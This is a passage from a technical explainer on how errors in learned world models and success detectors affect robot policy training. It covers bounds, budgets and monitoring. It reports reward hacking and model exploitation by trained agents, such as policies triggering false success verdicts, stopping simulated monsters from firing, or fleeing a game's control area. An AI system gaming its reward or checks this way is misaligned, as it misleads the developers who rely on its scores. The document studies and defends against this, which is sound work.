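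The proof applies the detector to generated rollouts, so the detector's error rate on real video can't be used as ε_eval. Suppose a world model always generates the right outcome but blurs the gripper, and the detector misreads 2% of real videos and 20% of blurred ones. A developer who compares only outcomes will find no simulator error, add the 2%, and expect the two success rates to differ by at most 0.02, but they could differ by as much as 0.20.

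One can rearrange the proof to use the detector's error on real video. The simulator term must then include every difference that could affect the detector, even blur that doesn't change the outcome.

### Is reward error the smaller problem?

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, conclude from the simulation lemma that reward error "is not severe compared to the model error". *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* reaches a similar result for latent models. In these models, the effect of dynamics error can grow with the square of the planning horizon, while the effect of the reward model's own error grows only linearly. In the table above, the dynamics term is nearly 50 times the reward term at a discount of 0.99.

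That comparison assumes the robot can earn a reward of 1 on every step. If it instead earns 1 only once, for completing the task, *V*ₘₐₓ is 1 and the dynamics term falls from 49.5 to 0.495. The reward term is still 1 if the reward model scores every step, because small false rewards can add up over the rollout. That is about twice the dynamics term and equal to the full value of success. If the reward model scores the rollout only once, its error counts only once.

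An ε_R of 0.01 is also a much stronger condition than 99% accuracy, because ε_R is the largest error on any state. A yes-or-no detector's error on each state is either 0 or 1, so misreading a single state makes ε_R equal to 1. When rewards go up to 1 per step, the reward term alone then equals the highest possible value. Luo and colleagues make the same criticism of the lemma's dynamics error, which they say is hard to achieve or assess in practice. The calculation with 0.01 for both errors therefore assumes a reward model far better than any detector in the benchmarks.

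The largest error also has to cover states that exist only in generated video, such as a mug that has partly merged with the plate. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) cites evidence that models trained on raw pixels easily generate configurations the real system could never produce. A reward model trained on real recordings has seen no examples of these, so a low error on held-out recordings is weak evidence that it will score them correctly. Erik Talvitie's method addresses this gap by training the reward model on the world model's own states.

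The survey's reading made more sense in its own setting. The survey notes that the reward function is often explicitly defined and leaves it out of the later bounds, but a generated world doesn't come with a reward function.

An exact formula gives a fairer comparison than a worst-case bound. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) write the gap as

$$J - \hat J = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[(r - \hat r) + \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}\hat V - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\hat V\big)\Big],$$

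where *J* is the policy's real value averaged over starting states, and the outer average covers the states and actions the policy visits in the real environment, with later steps discounted. The subscripts *P* and *P̂* mark averages over real and generated next states. A dynamics error counts only to the extent that it changes the expected future value, so a tablecloth in the wrong shade may count for nothing. A reward error of 0.01 has the same effect as a dynamics error that changes the discounted future value by 0.01.

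The average covers only real states, but the detector's mistakes on generated frames still affect it through the value *V̂*, which includes every reward the policy would collect in the world model. If a small dynamics error leads to an impossible scene that the detector scores as a success, the formula counts the whole false reward. The two kinds of error are then hard to separate, because the wrong transition would have had little effect if the detector had rejected the scene.

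The formula also explains why a poor simulator can rank policies well. Subtracting one policy's formula from another's cancels any constant error they share, but leaves errors specific to one policy, which can put the two in the wrong order. Ariq and Ahmad tested this with 45 policies in each of two simulated running and walking tasks. For pairs from the same training run, the error in the difference between two policies was 67% of the sum of their separate errors in one task and 11% in the other. Cancellation can therefore be large, but it varies too much between tasks to rely on.

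### Errors measured as distances

Counting misplaced probability can heavily penalize a video model for harmless mistakes. If a generated mug always stands a millimetre from where the real one would be, the predicted state is never exactly right, so the simulator error is 1. Pixel error avoids this problem, but Jiang shows that a small pixel error doesn't imply a small probability error, so a developer can't use it in the simulation lemma. A small pixel error limits the error in value only if similar images also have similar values.

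*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) builds that requirement into its bound, which uses Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Let *L_f*, *L*_π and *L_r* be the constants for the dynamics, the policy and the reward, and let ε_dyn be the largest distance between the predicted and the true next state.

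Suppose the generated state is a distance *d* from the real one. The policy sees a different state, so its action differs by up to *L*_π*d*. The dynamics then turn the combined difference into a new one, and the model adds its own error:

$$d_{t+1} \le L_f(1+L_\pi)\,d_t + \epsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

The resulting difference in true reward is at most *L_r*(1 + *L*_π)*d*, and the reward model's error comes on top. Adding up the discounted differences over all steps gives

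$$|J - \hat J| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r(1+L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\big(1-\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)\big)}\,\epsilon_{\text{dyn}}.$$

The factor multiplying the dynamics error depends heavily on the policy's sensitivity, *L*_π. With a discount of 0.9, an *L_f* of 0.5 and an *L_r* of 1, that factor is about 42 when *L*_π is 0.5 and 180 when *L*_π is 1. The factor multiplying the reward error is 10 in both cases.

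The sum is finite only if γ*L_f*(1 + *L*_π) is less than 1. Under this contraction condition, discounting must shrink differences faster than the dynamics and the policy magnify them. Many robot tasks don't meet this condition. Two mugs a centimetre apart are still a centimetre apart a moment later if nothing touches them, so *L_f* is at least 1. At a discount of 0.99, *L*_π then has to be below about 0.01, which means the policy's actions barely change with its observations. Timor and colleagues leave open what happens when the condition fails.

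The bound also requires a finite *L_r*, which a yes-or-no reward doesn't have. At the edge of the plate, moving the mug even a tiny distance can change the reward from 0 to 1. The bound suits smooth control problems with graded rewards. For the mug task, it is a guide to what makes errors grow but doesn't guarantee a limit on them.

Even when the conditions hold, the bound is usually far larger than the actual gap. Timor and colleagues compared the two in 525 configurations, 150 of them synthetic and 375 from a standard family of linear control problems. The bound held in every configuration. The median ratio of the bound to the actual gap was about 65 overall, 29 for the control problems and 286 for the synthetic ones. But in the tightest cases the actual gap was 99.9% of the bound, so dividing the bound by 65 would not give a safe estimate.

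### Dividing a budget between dynamics and rewards

With separate terms for the two errors, one can ask what to spend money on. A dynamics sample records a state, an action and the state that followed. A reward sample records a state, an action and its score, which may require a person's judgment. Timor and colleagues assume that each error falls as a power of the number of samples *N*, with exponent α for the dynamics and β for the reward. At the best split, an extra dollar lowers the bound by the same amount whichever kind of sample it buys. Their result then simplifies to

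$$\frac{\text{spending on dynamics}}{\text{spending on rewards}} = \frac{\alpha \times \text{dynamics term}}{\beta \times \text{reward term}},$$

where the terms are those of the bound at the chosen split. The larger source of error deserves more money, but so does the one that responds better to data.

To measure how fast each error falls as the training data grows, the team built a toy environment from small random neural networks, with 12 numbers for the state and 4 for the action. They trained networks of the same design to imitate the dynamics and the reward, using between 2,000 and 200,000 samples. Both errors fell as a power of the number of samples, with an exponent of 0.96 for the reward and 0.11 for the dynamics. Ten times as much data therefore cut the reward error by 89% and the dynamics error by only 22%.

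If those exponents applied to the mug task, with a dynamics term of 0.45 and a reward term of 0.05, the products in the formula would be 0.0495 and 0.048. The best split would therefore be about even, although the dynamics would cause nine times as much error as the reward. With a larger budget, the reward term shrinks faster than the dynamics term, so a larger share of the money should go to dynamics. Longer planning horizons also shift the best split toward dynamics, because dynamics errors have more time to spread.

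The exponents may not hold in other settings. The team suggests that the reward was easier to learn because it is a single number, and a video model has to predict far more than 12 numbers. But in the same paper, the team fitted error curves for 30 of the linear control problems, and both exponents were close to 1 there, so the ninefold difference is specific to the toy environment. The experiment also measured average squared errors, whereas the bound uses the largest error.

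The formula predicts the direction of a change more reliably than it predicts amounts. When the team used the actual sensitivity of a policy's value to each error, the predicted ratios in nonlinear test cases were typically within about 6% of the best ones. When it used Lipschitz constants instead, the formula overstated the ideal ratio of dynamics to reward samples by a factor of nearly 2,000 in the control problems. For a generated world, it is probably more useful to run a simple pilot study by adding some data of each kind, retraining, and seeing which reduces the measured gap more per dollar.

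### Random errors and consistent errors

A bound on the size of a reward error doesn't show whether the error is random or consistent, but the two kinds affect training very differently. Timor and colleagues show this for REINFORCE, a basic algorithm for improving a policy. REINFORCE calculates which change to the policy would make the actions in a rollout more likely, multiplies that change by the rewards that followed, and averages over many rollouts.

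Suppose each reward contains a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to what happened in the rollout. Multiplied by the change to the policy, it still averages zero, so the expected update stays the same. The errors only make the update noisier, and the extra variance is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2 H W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where σ² is the variance of the error, *H* the number of steps, *K* the number of rollouts, and *W* a measure of how strongly the action probabilities respond to changes in the policy. Doubling the number of rollouts halves this limit.

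A consistent error, or bias, doesn't shrink in this way. Let *B* be the total bias that the policy collects on average, and ∇*B* the way it changes as the policy changes. The average squared error of the update is

$$\frac{\text{variance of one rollout's update}}{K} + \lVert\nabla B\rVert^2,$$

and only the first part depends on the number of rollouts. If a scorer adds 0.1 to the final score of every rollout, ∇*B* is zero and no harm follows. If it adds 0.3 only when the mug stands behind the plate, the policy can collect more by putting the mug there, so the update favours doing so.

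Averaging more scores reduces random error but not a consistent bias. If final scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean of 100 scores is typically off by 0.05 and the mean of 10,000 by 0.005. The extra 0.3 for a mug behind the plate is still 0.3 when averaged over 10,000 attempts.

These results assume rollouts in the real environment. Averaging over more rollouts in a world model gives a better estimate of how to improve the policy in the generated world, but it doesn't remove the model's systematic errors. For example, if the model consistently turns near misses into successes, those errors act like a biased reward.

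If label errors are random, paying for more careful labels is often unnecessary. Having five independent raters score each video cuts the variance of the average score to a fifth, but costs five times as much. In Timor and colleagues' bound, rating five times as many rollouts once each removes just as much label noise. More rollouts also reduce the ordinary randomness in the update, so they are the better choice if generating them takes little compute. Neither option corrects errors that all raters share, such as those caused by a misleading camera angle.

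### Random mistakes by a yes-or-no detector

A yes-or-no detector can't make errors that average zero on each attempt. On a failure it can only score too high, and on a success only too low. If it passes failures at a false positive rate *f* and misses successes at a rate *m*, failures earn *f* on average and successes earn 1 − *m*. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - f - m,$$

a quantity known as Youden's index (and unrelated to the policy value *J* above). As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains for language models trained on problems with checkable answers, comparing attempts within a group removes the constant *f*, and the learning signal shrinks in proportion to Youden's index.

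*Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies the same kind of training and finds a sharp threshold when the index is zero. Above zero, wrong answers die out and errors mainly slow the learning. At zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers, and below zero, wrong answers take over. In the example of 1,000 attempts, the world model and detector together passed 73% of real successes and 13.5% of real failures, so the index is about 0.6. Most of the passed attempts were really failures, but a real success still earned much more reward on average than a real failure.

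This is encouraging only if the mistakes are spread evenly over the failures. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined models trained to write code, with rewards based on imperfect tests. In one run, a check of overall performance found no meaningful harm, yet close to half of the reward that leaked through gaps in the tests went to programs with real bugs. These programs were concentrated on particular tasks, and the average error rate hid this pattern.

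The same thing can happen with the mug. Suppose a detector passes 90% of successes, 95% of attempts that leave the mug half over the rim, and 1% of all other failures. If the rim cases make up 4% of failures, the overall false positive rate is about 5% and the index is 0.85, which looks safe. But leaving the mug on the rim earns an average reward of 0.95, while placing it properly earns 0.90. Training can therefore favour leaving it on the rim, and the overall false positive rate rises as more attempts end there.

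The policy can also react to a false reward during the rollout, as the agent did in the text adventure that Gou and colleagues describe. A false score on a generated screen is therefore both a dynamics error and a reward error, and fixing only the reward calculation would not stop the agent from acting on the false score.

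## Recognising when the agent exploits the errors

A test on recorded attempts measures how often a world model or detector makes errors on the behaviour of the policy that made the recordings. Each training update then makes high-scoring actions more common, whether they worked or scored well only because of an error, so an error that barely affected the test can come to dominate training.

Researchers call exploiting errors in the reward "reward hacking", and exploiting errors in the world model's dynamics "model exploitation". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about machine learning, similarly distinguishes flawed rewards from flawed environments. In one example of a flawed reward, an agent rewarded for seeing new images in a Pokémon game stayed in one place to watch animated water and flowers. Flaws in a physics simulator let agents playing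 hide-and-seek push ramps out through the walls. In a generated world, both the environment and the reward may be learned networks, so a policy can find flaws of either kind.

### How a 1% flaw takes over

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at the mug task in an accurate world model. In 990 of them it tries to put the mug on the plate, and it succeeds 30% of the time. In the other ten it happens to push the mug behind the plate, and the detector wrongly passes nine of those. The detector judges every other attempt correctly, so it passes 306 attempts in total, 297 of them real successes. Its precision is 97% and its false positive rate is 1.3%, which most developers would be happy with.

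Pushing the mug behind the plate earns 0.9 on average and an honest attempt earns 0.3, so if the policy learns by imitating the attempts that passed, the ratio of pushes to honest attempts triples every round. The table shows the result if the robot gets no better at honest attempts.

| Round | Attempts that push the mug behind the plate | Score in the world model | Real success rate | Share of reward from the flaw |
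|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 31% | 30% | 3% |
| 1 | 3% | 32% | 29% | 8% |
| 2 | 8% | 35% | 28% | 21% |
| 3 | 21% | 43% | 24% | 45% |
| 4 | 45% | 57% | 17% | 71% |
| 5 | 71% | 73% | 9% | 88% |
| 6 | 88% | 83% | 4% | 96% |

By round 4 most of the reward comes from the flaw, and by round 6 the detector's precision has fallen from 97% to 4%, although the detector hasn't changed. The score rises steadily throughout, so on its own it looks like progress.

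A real policy would also improve at honest attempts, and if its success rate passed 90% before the pushes took over, the flaw would start to die out. Flaws are therefore most dangerous when the task is hard and the starting policy is weak. Even a rare flaw is dangerous, because one that begins in 0.1% of attempts needs only about two more rounds to take over. A test of 200 attempts would miss it 82% of the time, while a training run of 100,000 rollouts would include it about 100 times even if it never became more common.

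Planning can have the same effect without any learning. Suppose a planner imagines 300 candidate plans and picks the one with the best score. If each candidate has a 1% chance of wrongly getting an unbeatable score, the planner picks a wrongly scored plan 95% of the time. In *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how further optimisation affected plans made inside a frozen world model. On a task called Wall, success in the actual environment peaked at 57.6% after 11 rounds of refinement and fell to 35.6% after 30, even though the predicted cost kept falling. On the block-pushing task PushT, success levelled off instead.

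Optimisation doesn't always create a large gap between predicted and actual returns. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared the two over 30 episodes of a task in which an agent swings up a jointed pendulum, and found only small differences. The paper attributes this to the agent predicting only a short way ahead and replanning at every step, which leaves errors little time to build up.

### Monsters that stopped firing

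The best-known case of model exploitation comes from a VizDoom experiment in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). In the task, monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the agent. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. The world model learned from games played at random to predict the next compressed frame and the probability that the agent had died. The episode ended when that probability passed 50%, so the reward depended entirely on a predicted end signal.

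In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that extinguished it. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the agent received the world model's internal memory as an input, which gave it an efficient way to look for such tricks.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the world model's errors harder to exploit by adding randomness. The model predicts a range of possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely it samples from them. At a higher temperature, fireballs behave less predictably, so a trick that relies on one exact response works less often. They trained agents at five temperatures and tested them in the real game, where an agent acting at random survives 210 steps on average.

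| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 did better in the real game than in its harder, imagined version. At 1.30 the imagined game became too difficult, and the real score dropped, although it varied less from game to game. Ha and Schmidhuber needed real scores to choose the temperature, because the setting with the highest imagined score had the worst real score.

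At a temperature of 0.10, the world model got stuck in one kind of outcome, where the monsters never fired whatever the agent did. The agent therefore had no need to exploit the model's errors and no reason to learn to dodge. A large gap between imagined and real scores shows that training has gone wrong, but not that the policy learned to exploit a flaw.

Something similar still happens in robotics. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt a published world model of a four-legged robot from recordings that contain no falls. The policies Singh tested fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but in all 80 episodes run in a physics engine. Their imagined states were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original developers' working policy. This world model predicts body and joint measurements, not video, and Singh didn't test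 it on a real robot.

More accurate predictions didn't solve the problem. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the developers' released model on new physics data. All 18 predicted better than the original both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed.

### Rising reward without any success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of reward hacking. They trained a robot to fit a nut onto a peg, with success verdicts from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL as the only reward. Over five training runs the reward rose, but the robot never completed the task. Qwen3-VL often classified an attempt as a success when the robot had only picked the object up, and the policy learned to trigger those false positives.

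This happened in MetaWorld, a conventional physics simulator rather than a generated world, so the dynamics were the task's true dynamics and the failure came entirely from the reward. In a generated world, the scorer could make the same mistakes, and there would also be hallucinated successes.

The team's remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the scorer's instruction before training starts. It needs between three and ten successful demonstrations and works as follows:

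1. It cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive steps. Clips that stop before the task is complete are negative examples.
2. A second vision-language model looks at a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the scorer's mistakes, and proposes a new instruction.
3. If the new instruction scores better on the clips, it replaces the old one. This repeats 100 times.

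The score for an instruction is the share of negative clips it rejects plus 0.01 times the share of positive clips it accepts. The weight on accepted positives is small because the team worried much more about false positives than about missed successes. But this means an instruction that rejects every clip scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Once the search finds such an instruction, it rarely finds a better one, so the team runs the search ten times and keeps the best result.

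On a task of moving a can, the original instruction accepted all of the positive clips but also 26.1% of the negative ones. The new instruction accepted 68.8% of the positive clips and none of the negative ones. The policy trained with the new instruction did better, even though Youden's index, which determines the speed of learning when mistakes are random, fell from 0.74 to 0.69. This is probably because the original false positives weren't random. Many occurred when the robot had picked up the can, which a policy can easily learn to repeat. The acceptance rates come from the same three demonstrations used in the search, so the scorer probably makes more mistakes on new attempts.

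Tuned instructions raised success rates in MetaWorld by up to 40% compared with the original instructions. On a real robot arm that had to put a lid on a pot, success was 20% higher after about 100 episodes, and similar to training with a hand-written success test. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that a tuned instruction may suit only the conditions in the demonstrations. One described a blue stick as red because the stick looked red to the model when it was next to the gripper. Such an instruction could easily fail on generated frames. Like RoboReward's shortened videos, the negative clips contain no real failures.

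### Why some exploit almost always exists

A better world model or detector leaves fewer errors to exploit, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that almost any remaining error in the dynamics leaves some opening. The paper calls a world model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. With *J* for a policy's real value and *Ĵ* for its value in the world model under the same rewards, this means that there are two policies π and π′ with

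$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

For example, a policy that sets the mug down gently might succeed 60% of the time in reality and 50% in the world model, while one that drops it from a height might succeed 40% of the time in reality and 70% in the world model. A developer who trusted the world model would choose the worse policy.

The main theorem covers any set of policies that includes some policy along with every sufficiently small change to it. Neural network training normally searches a set at least roughly like this. On such a set, a world model is either exploitable, or ranks every pair of policies correctly, or is trivial, meaning that it gives all policies the same value. (The theorem also assumes that the real values differ.)

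The proof compares the direction of change that improves a policy's value fastest in reality with the one that does so in the world model. Suppose a policy has two adjustable settings. In reality, raising the first by one unit adds 2 points to the success rate, and raising the second adds 1. In the world model, the effects are 1 and 2. Lowering the first setting by one unit and raising the second by one then raises the success rate by 1 point in the world model but lowers it by 1 point in reality, so the world model ranks the new policy above the old one even though it is worse. Such a change exists whenever the two directions differ. If they are the same for every policy, the two rankings must be identical.

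Restricting training to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best. It also holds for policies that are almost deterministic.

Reward hacking has the same definition, with a wrong reward in place of wrong dynamics, and the same theorem applies to it. Whenever wrong dynamics reverse the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward would also reverse it in the real environment, so a reversed ranking isn't enough to tell which component is wrong. However, a wrong reward can cause some reversals that wrong dynamics can't. For example, if the true reward is given only for pressing a left button and the wrong reward only for pressing a right button, the wrong reward reverses the ranking, but no change in the dynamics could.

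The two problems also differ when there are finitely many policies, such as eight saved versions. An earlier theorem guarantees that, apart from degenerate cases, some imperfect reward never reverses the ranking of any two of them. The same conditions don't guarantee this for dynamics, and the paper leaves open which conditions would.

### The safe horizon and the size of the harm

Since tiny reversals are almost unavoidable, the paper also asks when large ones are impossible. It calls a world model ε-exploitable if two policies are in the wrong order by more than ε both in reality and in the model. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the world model misplaces in one step. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, reversals larger than ε are impossible if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

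$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's tighter version of the simulation lemma. Suppose the world model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most *B*. The model can reverse the ranking of the two policies only if it overestimates the worse one and underestimates the better one by more than 2ε in total, which is impossible if *B* is at most ε.

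If the world model misplaces at most 0.5% of the probability in any step (δ = 0.005), the guarantee rules out reversals larger than 1 (ε = 1) for horizons up to about 15 steps, which corresponds to a discount of 0.93. At a discount of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and the same δ rules out only reversals larger than 33, on values that can't exceed 100. Ruling out reversals larger than 1 at that discount would require a δ of no more than about 0.01%. The simpler rule √(ε/δ) gives a slightly shorter horizon of 14 steps in the first example.

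These theorems show only that a bad pair of policies exists. Training may never find it, and it may do little damage. In the example with two settings, training follows the world model's direction of steepest improvement, raising the second setting twice as much as the first. For every 5 points this adds in the world model, it adds 4 in reality, so training works even though the world model is exploitable. Training in imperfect world models has also improved policies on real robots, so exploitability alone is a poor reason to avoid such models.

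Developers can't infer much about typical harm from the safe horizon either, because it assumes the worst case, like the simulation lemma behind it. It also assumes finitely many states and actions. The paper says small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter in practice, but developers can find out how much they matter only by monitoring the training run.

### Monitoring a training run

The most direct check is to run the current policy at regular intervals in both the world model and the real environment, from the same starting images, and compare the success rates. The change in the gap matters more than its size, because many world models are biased from the start. Quevedo and colleagues' model scored the OpenVLA policy about 25 percentage points too low in the LIBERO tests, so an imagined score that rose to match the real one could itself be a sign of exploitation.

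Small gaps take many real attempts to detect. In round 3 of the mug example, the gap is 19 points, and 50 real attempts would probably be enough to detect it, since the standard error would be about 6 points. In round 2, the gap is 7.5 points, and it would take about 140 attempts for the gap to reach two standard errors.

Reviewers can catch a flaw earlier by watching videos. In round 1, when real and imagined success still differ by less than 3 points, 8% of the passed attempts exploit the flaw, so a random sample of 50 passed attempts has a 99% chance of including at least one that does. Reviewers should also watch the highest-scoring rollouts or, if the reward is only yes or no, passed rollouts that look unlike earlier ones. Dharna and colleagues include an account from Jakob Foerster, whose team trained agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II. Rewards were rising, but when the team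 watched the games, it found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control, so that the game's own competent computer player took over.

A reviewer can't recognise a hallucinated success that looks physically plausible. The developer therefore needs to run the actions from some of the top rollouts on the real robot or in a trusted simulator.

A second detector that plays no part in training can check far more rollouts than people can. It should differ as much as possible from the detector that supplies the reward, for example by using another underlying model or camera. If the training reward keeps rising while the second detector's score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the first detector. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this pattern a scissor curve and reports it in a setting without a world model, where the rate of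 reward hacking reached 42.6%. If developers add the second detector to the reward, the policy can learn to exploit it too, so they need a new one for monitoring.

Two detectors that watch the same generated video can both correctly report a success that would never happen in reality. One way to look for such cases is to generate the video again. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) does this during training and discards a success if the vision-language model judges the new video a failure. If a rising share of successes in a monitoring sample became failures when regenerated, that would suggest the policy is relying on unstable dynamics. This check would still miss errors that the world model makes every time.

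A detector can also miss a larger share of failures without any exploitation. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to place a cube in a tray, using the simulator's own success signal. A vision-language model judged the attempts but had no influence on training. Success rose from 66.8% with an untrained policy to 97.0% with the trained one. In some failures, the robot still held the cube above the tray floor. The judge passed 31.1% of these failures before training and 50.0% after, although the ones it passed fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts.

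More of the remaining failures had the cube below the tray's rim, where the rim hid the gap under the cube from the camera. In a separate test, the judge passed 148 of 160 such cases and none of 160 with the cube above the rim. Developers should therefore track false passes both as a share of all attempts and as a share of failures. If false passes rise only as a share of failures, the policy may just have stopped making the obvious mistakes, but exploitation is more likely if both shares rise.

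Before training begins, the developer should set a rule for when to stop, because a rising score makes it tempting to continue. The rule needs to depend on real outcomes. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a rule that stopped when the predicted cost levelled off missed the peak on Wall, because the cost kept falling. Measures of disagreement between predictions didn't reliably distinguish harmful from useful optimisation either. Singh tried internal checks of how fast errors grow and of whether joint positions match joint speeds, but neither worked as an alarm while the simulator was running.

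For the mug task, a developer might make 100 real attempts after every round and stop if any of these happens:

- The gap between imagined and real success has grown by more than 15 points since the start.
- Real success has been at least 10 points below its best value in two tests in a row.
- Among 50 passed rollouts, reviewers find three or more that fail in the same way.

In the example, the reviewers would probably notice the flaw and stop training in round 1 or 2. If they missed it, the developer would probably stop training in round 3 because of the gap. The developer would then return to the saved policy with the best real success rate and test it again on new attempts, since the best of several noisy results tends to be too high. Running the suspect actions on the real robot shows whether the detector or the world model needs repair.

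## Making rewards robust to errors in the generated world

Monitoring limits the damage after a policy starts exploiting a flaw. Developers can also make flaws less rewarding in advance by changing the detector's training data, the size of the reward, the rollouts or the world model itself. In controlled tests of these remedies, the largest average gain in policy success was five percentage points, from retraining the world model on real attempts by the improved policy. Collecting those attempts takes robot time.

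These safeguards all share three problems. A hallucinated success can look entirely normal, so a safeguard that reacts to strange-looking video will miss it. If a safeguard affects the reward, the policy can learn to exploit it too. A strict safeguard may also discard real successes, and a weak policy has few of those to learn from.

### Training the detector on flawed frames

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows how a reward function that is correct in the real environment can fail in an inaccurate world model. In the video game Shooter, a ship fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, a hit adds 10 and a bullseye adds 20, and the shape of the explosion shows which kind of hit it was. The world model predicted each pixel from a patch of the previous image that was too small to get the explosions right, so hits produced garbled shapes that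 never occur in the real game. A reward function based on the real explosions is perfect in the real game but misses these hits in the model. Since each shot still loses a point, the agent has little reason to fire.

Talvitie runs the same actions in the game and in the world model, then trains the reward model on each generated image paired with the points earned at that step in the real game. The reward model learns, for example, that a certain garbled explosion is worth 20 points. In the version of Shooter with this flaw, planning with the perfect reward function failed, and a reward model trained only on real images did poorly. With the paired training, the planner did about as well as with a perfect world model. Talvitie had also trained this world model to recover from its own mistakes, and planning in a conventionally trained one still failed.

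A bound on the error explains the result:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat V - V| \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|R(s_t,a_t)-\hat R(z_t,a_t)\big|$$

Here *V* is the expected discounted reward over *T* steps in the real game, and the hat marks the world model's version. The real state at step *t* is *s*, and *z* is the generated state after the same actions. The usual bound has a separate dynamics term, in which every wrong image counts as the largest possible reward error. In Talvitie's bound, a wrong image adds nothing as long as it receives the right reward.

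The proof assumes a deterministic environment and actions chosen independently of the state, such as random ones. A VLA policy violates the second assumption because it chooses actions based on the frames. Developers can still make the pairs by replaying recorded actions in the world model, but the proof's guarantee no longer applies.

Paired training also can't teach a detector to tell real successes from hallucinated ones if the videos look the same. In the earlier example of 1,000 mug attempts, the world model showed a success for 80 real successes and 90 real failures. If those 170 videos look alike, a detector can do no better than give each a 47% chance of being a real success. With a threshold of 0.5, it would reject them all, including the 80 real successes. Using the probability itself as the reward would still favor these videos over those that show a failure, which would score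 only about 2%, but hallucinated successes would earn as much as real ones.

*Trusting Imagined Futures* measured how much generated video reveals about real outcomes. Its reward model was trained on 32,000 pairs of imagined videos and simulator runs, then tested on picking the best of five short action sequences. It picked correctly 30% of the time when given only the starting image, the instruction and the actions, and 33% when also given the imagined video. A version given a recording of the simulator run instead of the imagined video reached 51%. Training on generated frames can therefore correct a detector's misreadings, but it can't restore information that the world model has lost.

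The pairs also go out of date, because a changed policy tries new actions and runs into new flaws. Talvitie's algorithm collects new paired rollouts in every round, some of them from states that the current policy visits. This would be expensive on a robot, but after changing the world model, a developer can replay the actions recorded in old attempts to make new pairs without using the robot.

### Paying less for doubtful video

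Another approach leaves the detector alone and reduces the reward when the video seems unreliable. MOPO, a 2020 method for learning from a fixed set of recordings, trains several world models and subtracts a penalty where they disagree:

$$\tilde r = \hat r - \lambda u$$

Here *r̂* is the predicted reward, *u* measures the disagreement and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL, from the same year, stops the rollout when the disagreement gets too high. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) points out that such methods gain robustness but lose coverage. The policy avoids unfamiliar situations, including those where it might have found a better way to do the task.

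Disagreement also says little about errors that all the models share, such as a success bias from training mostly on demonstrations.

Training several copies of a video model with billions of parameters takes a lot of compute. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* presents its check, which discards a success if a regenerated video shows a failure, as a counterpart to MOPO's penalty that needs less compute. If the model shows a success for a given action sequence with probability *q*, the check keeps a fraction *q* of the attempts that passed the first time. It therefore removes 90% of the false successes that appear 10% of the time, but only 5% of those that appear 95% of the time. It also removes half of the real successes that the model shows only half the time.

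The training algorithm drops a doubtful attempt from the group instead of scoring it as a failure, so it doesn't push the policy away from what may have been a good attempt. The check requires one extra rollout for every success, so the number of extra rollouts grows as the policy improves.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train a separate network to estimate how unreliable each piece of generated video is. To make training data, they replay recorded actions in the world model, eight frames at a time, and compare the result with the real frames. The comparison covers image content, depth, motion and image quality. One minus the average of the four scores is the hallucination score *H*, which the network learns to predict from the generated frames, the actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout. During policy training no real frames exist to compare with, so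 the network's prediction is all there is. The reward becomes

$$\hat R = (1-\alpha H)\,R,$$

where α sets the strength of the reduction. With α at 0.3, a success with an *H* of 0.5 earns 0.85 instead of 1. A failure earns 0 however doubtful the video is. MOPO's penalty, by contrast, makes an unfamiliar failure worse than a familiar one and so discourages exploration more.

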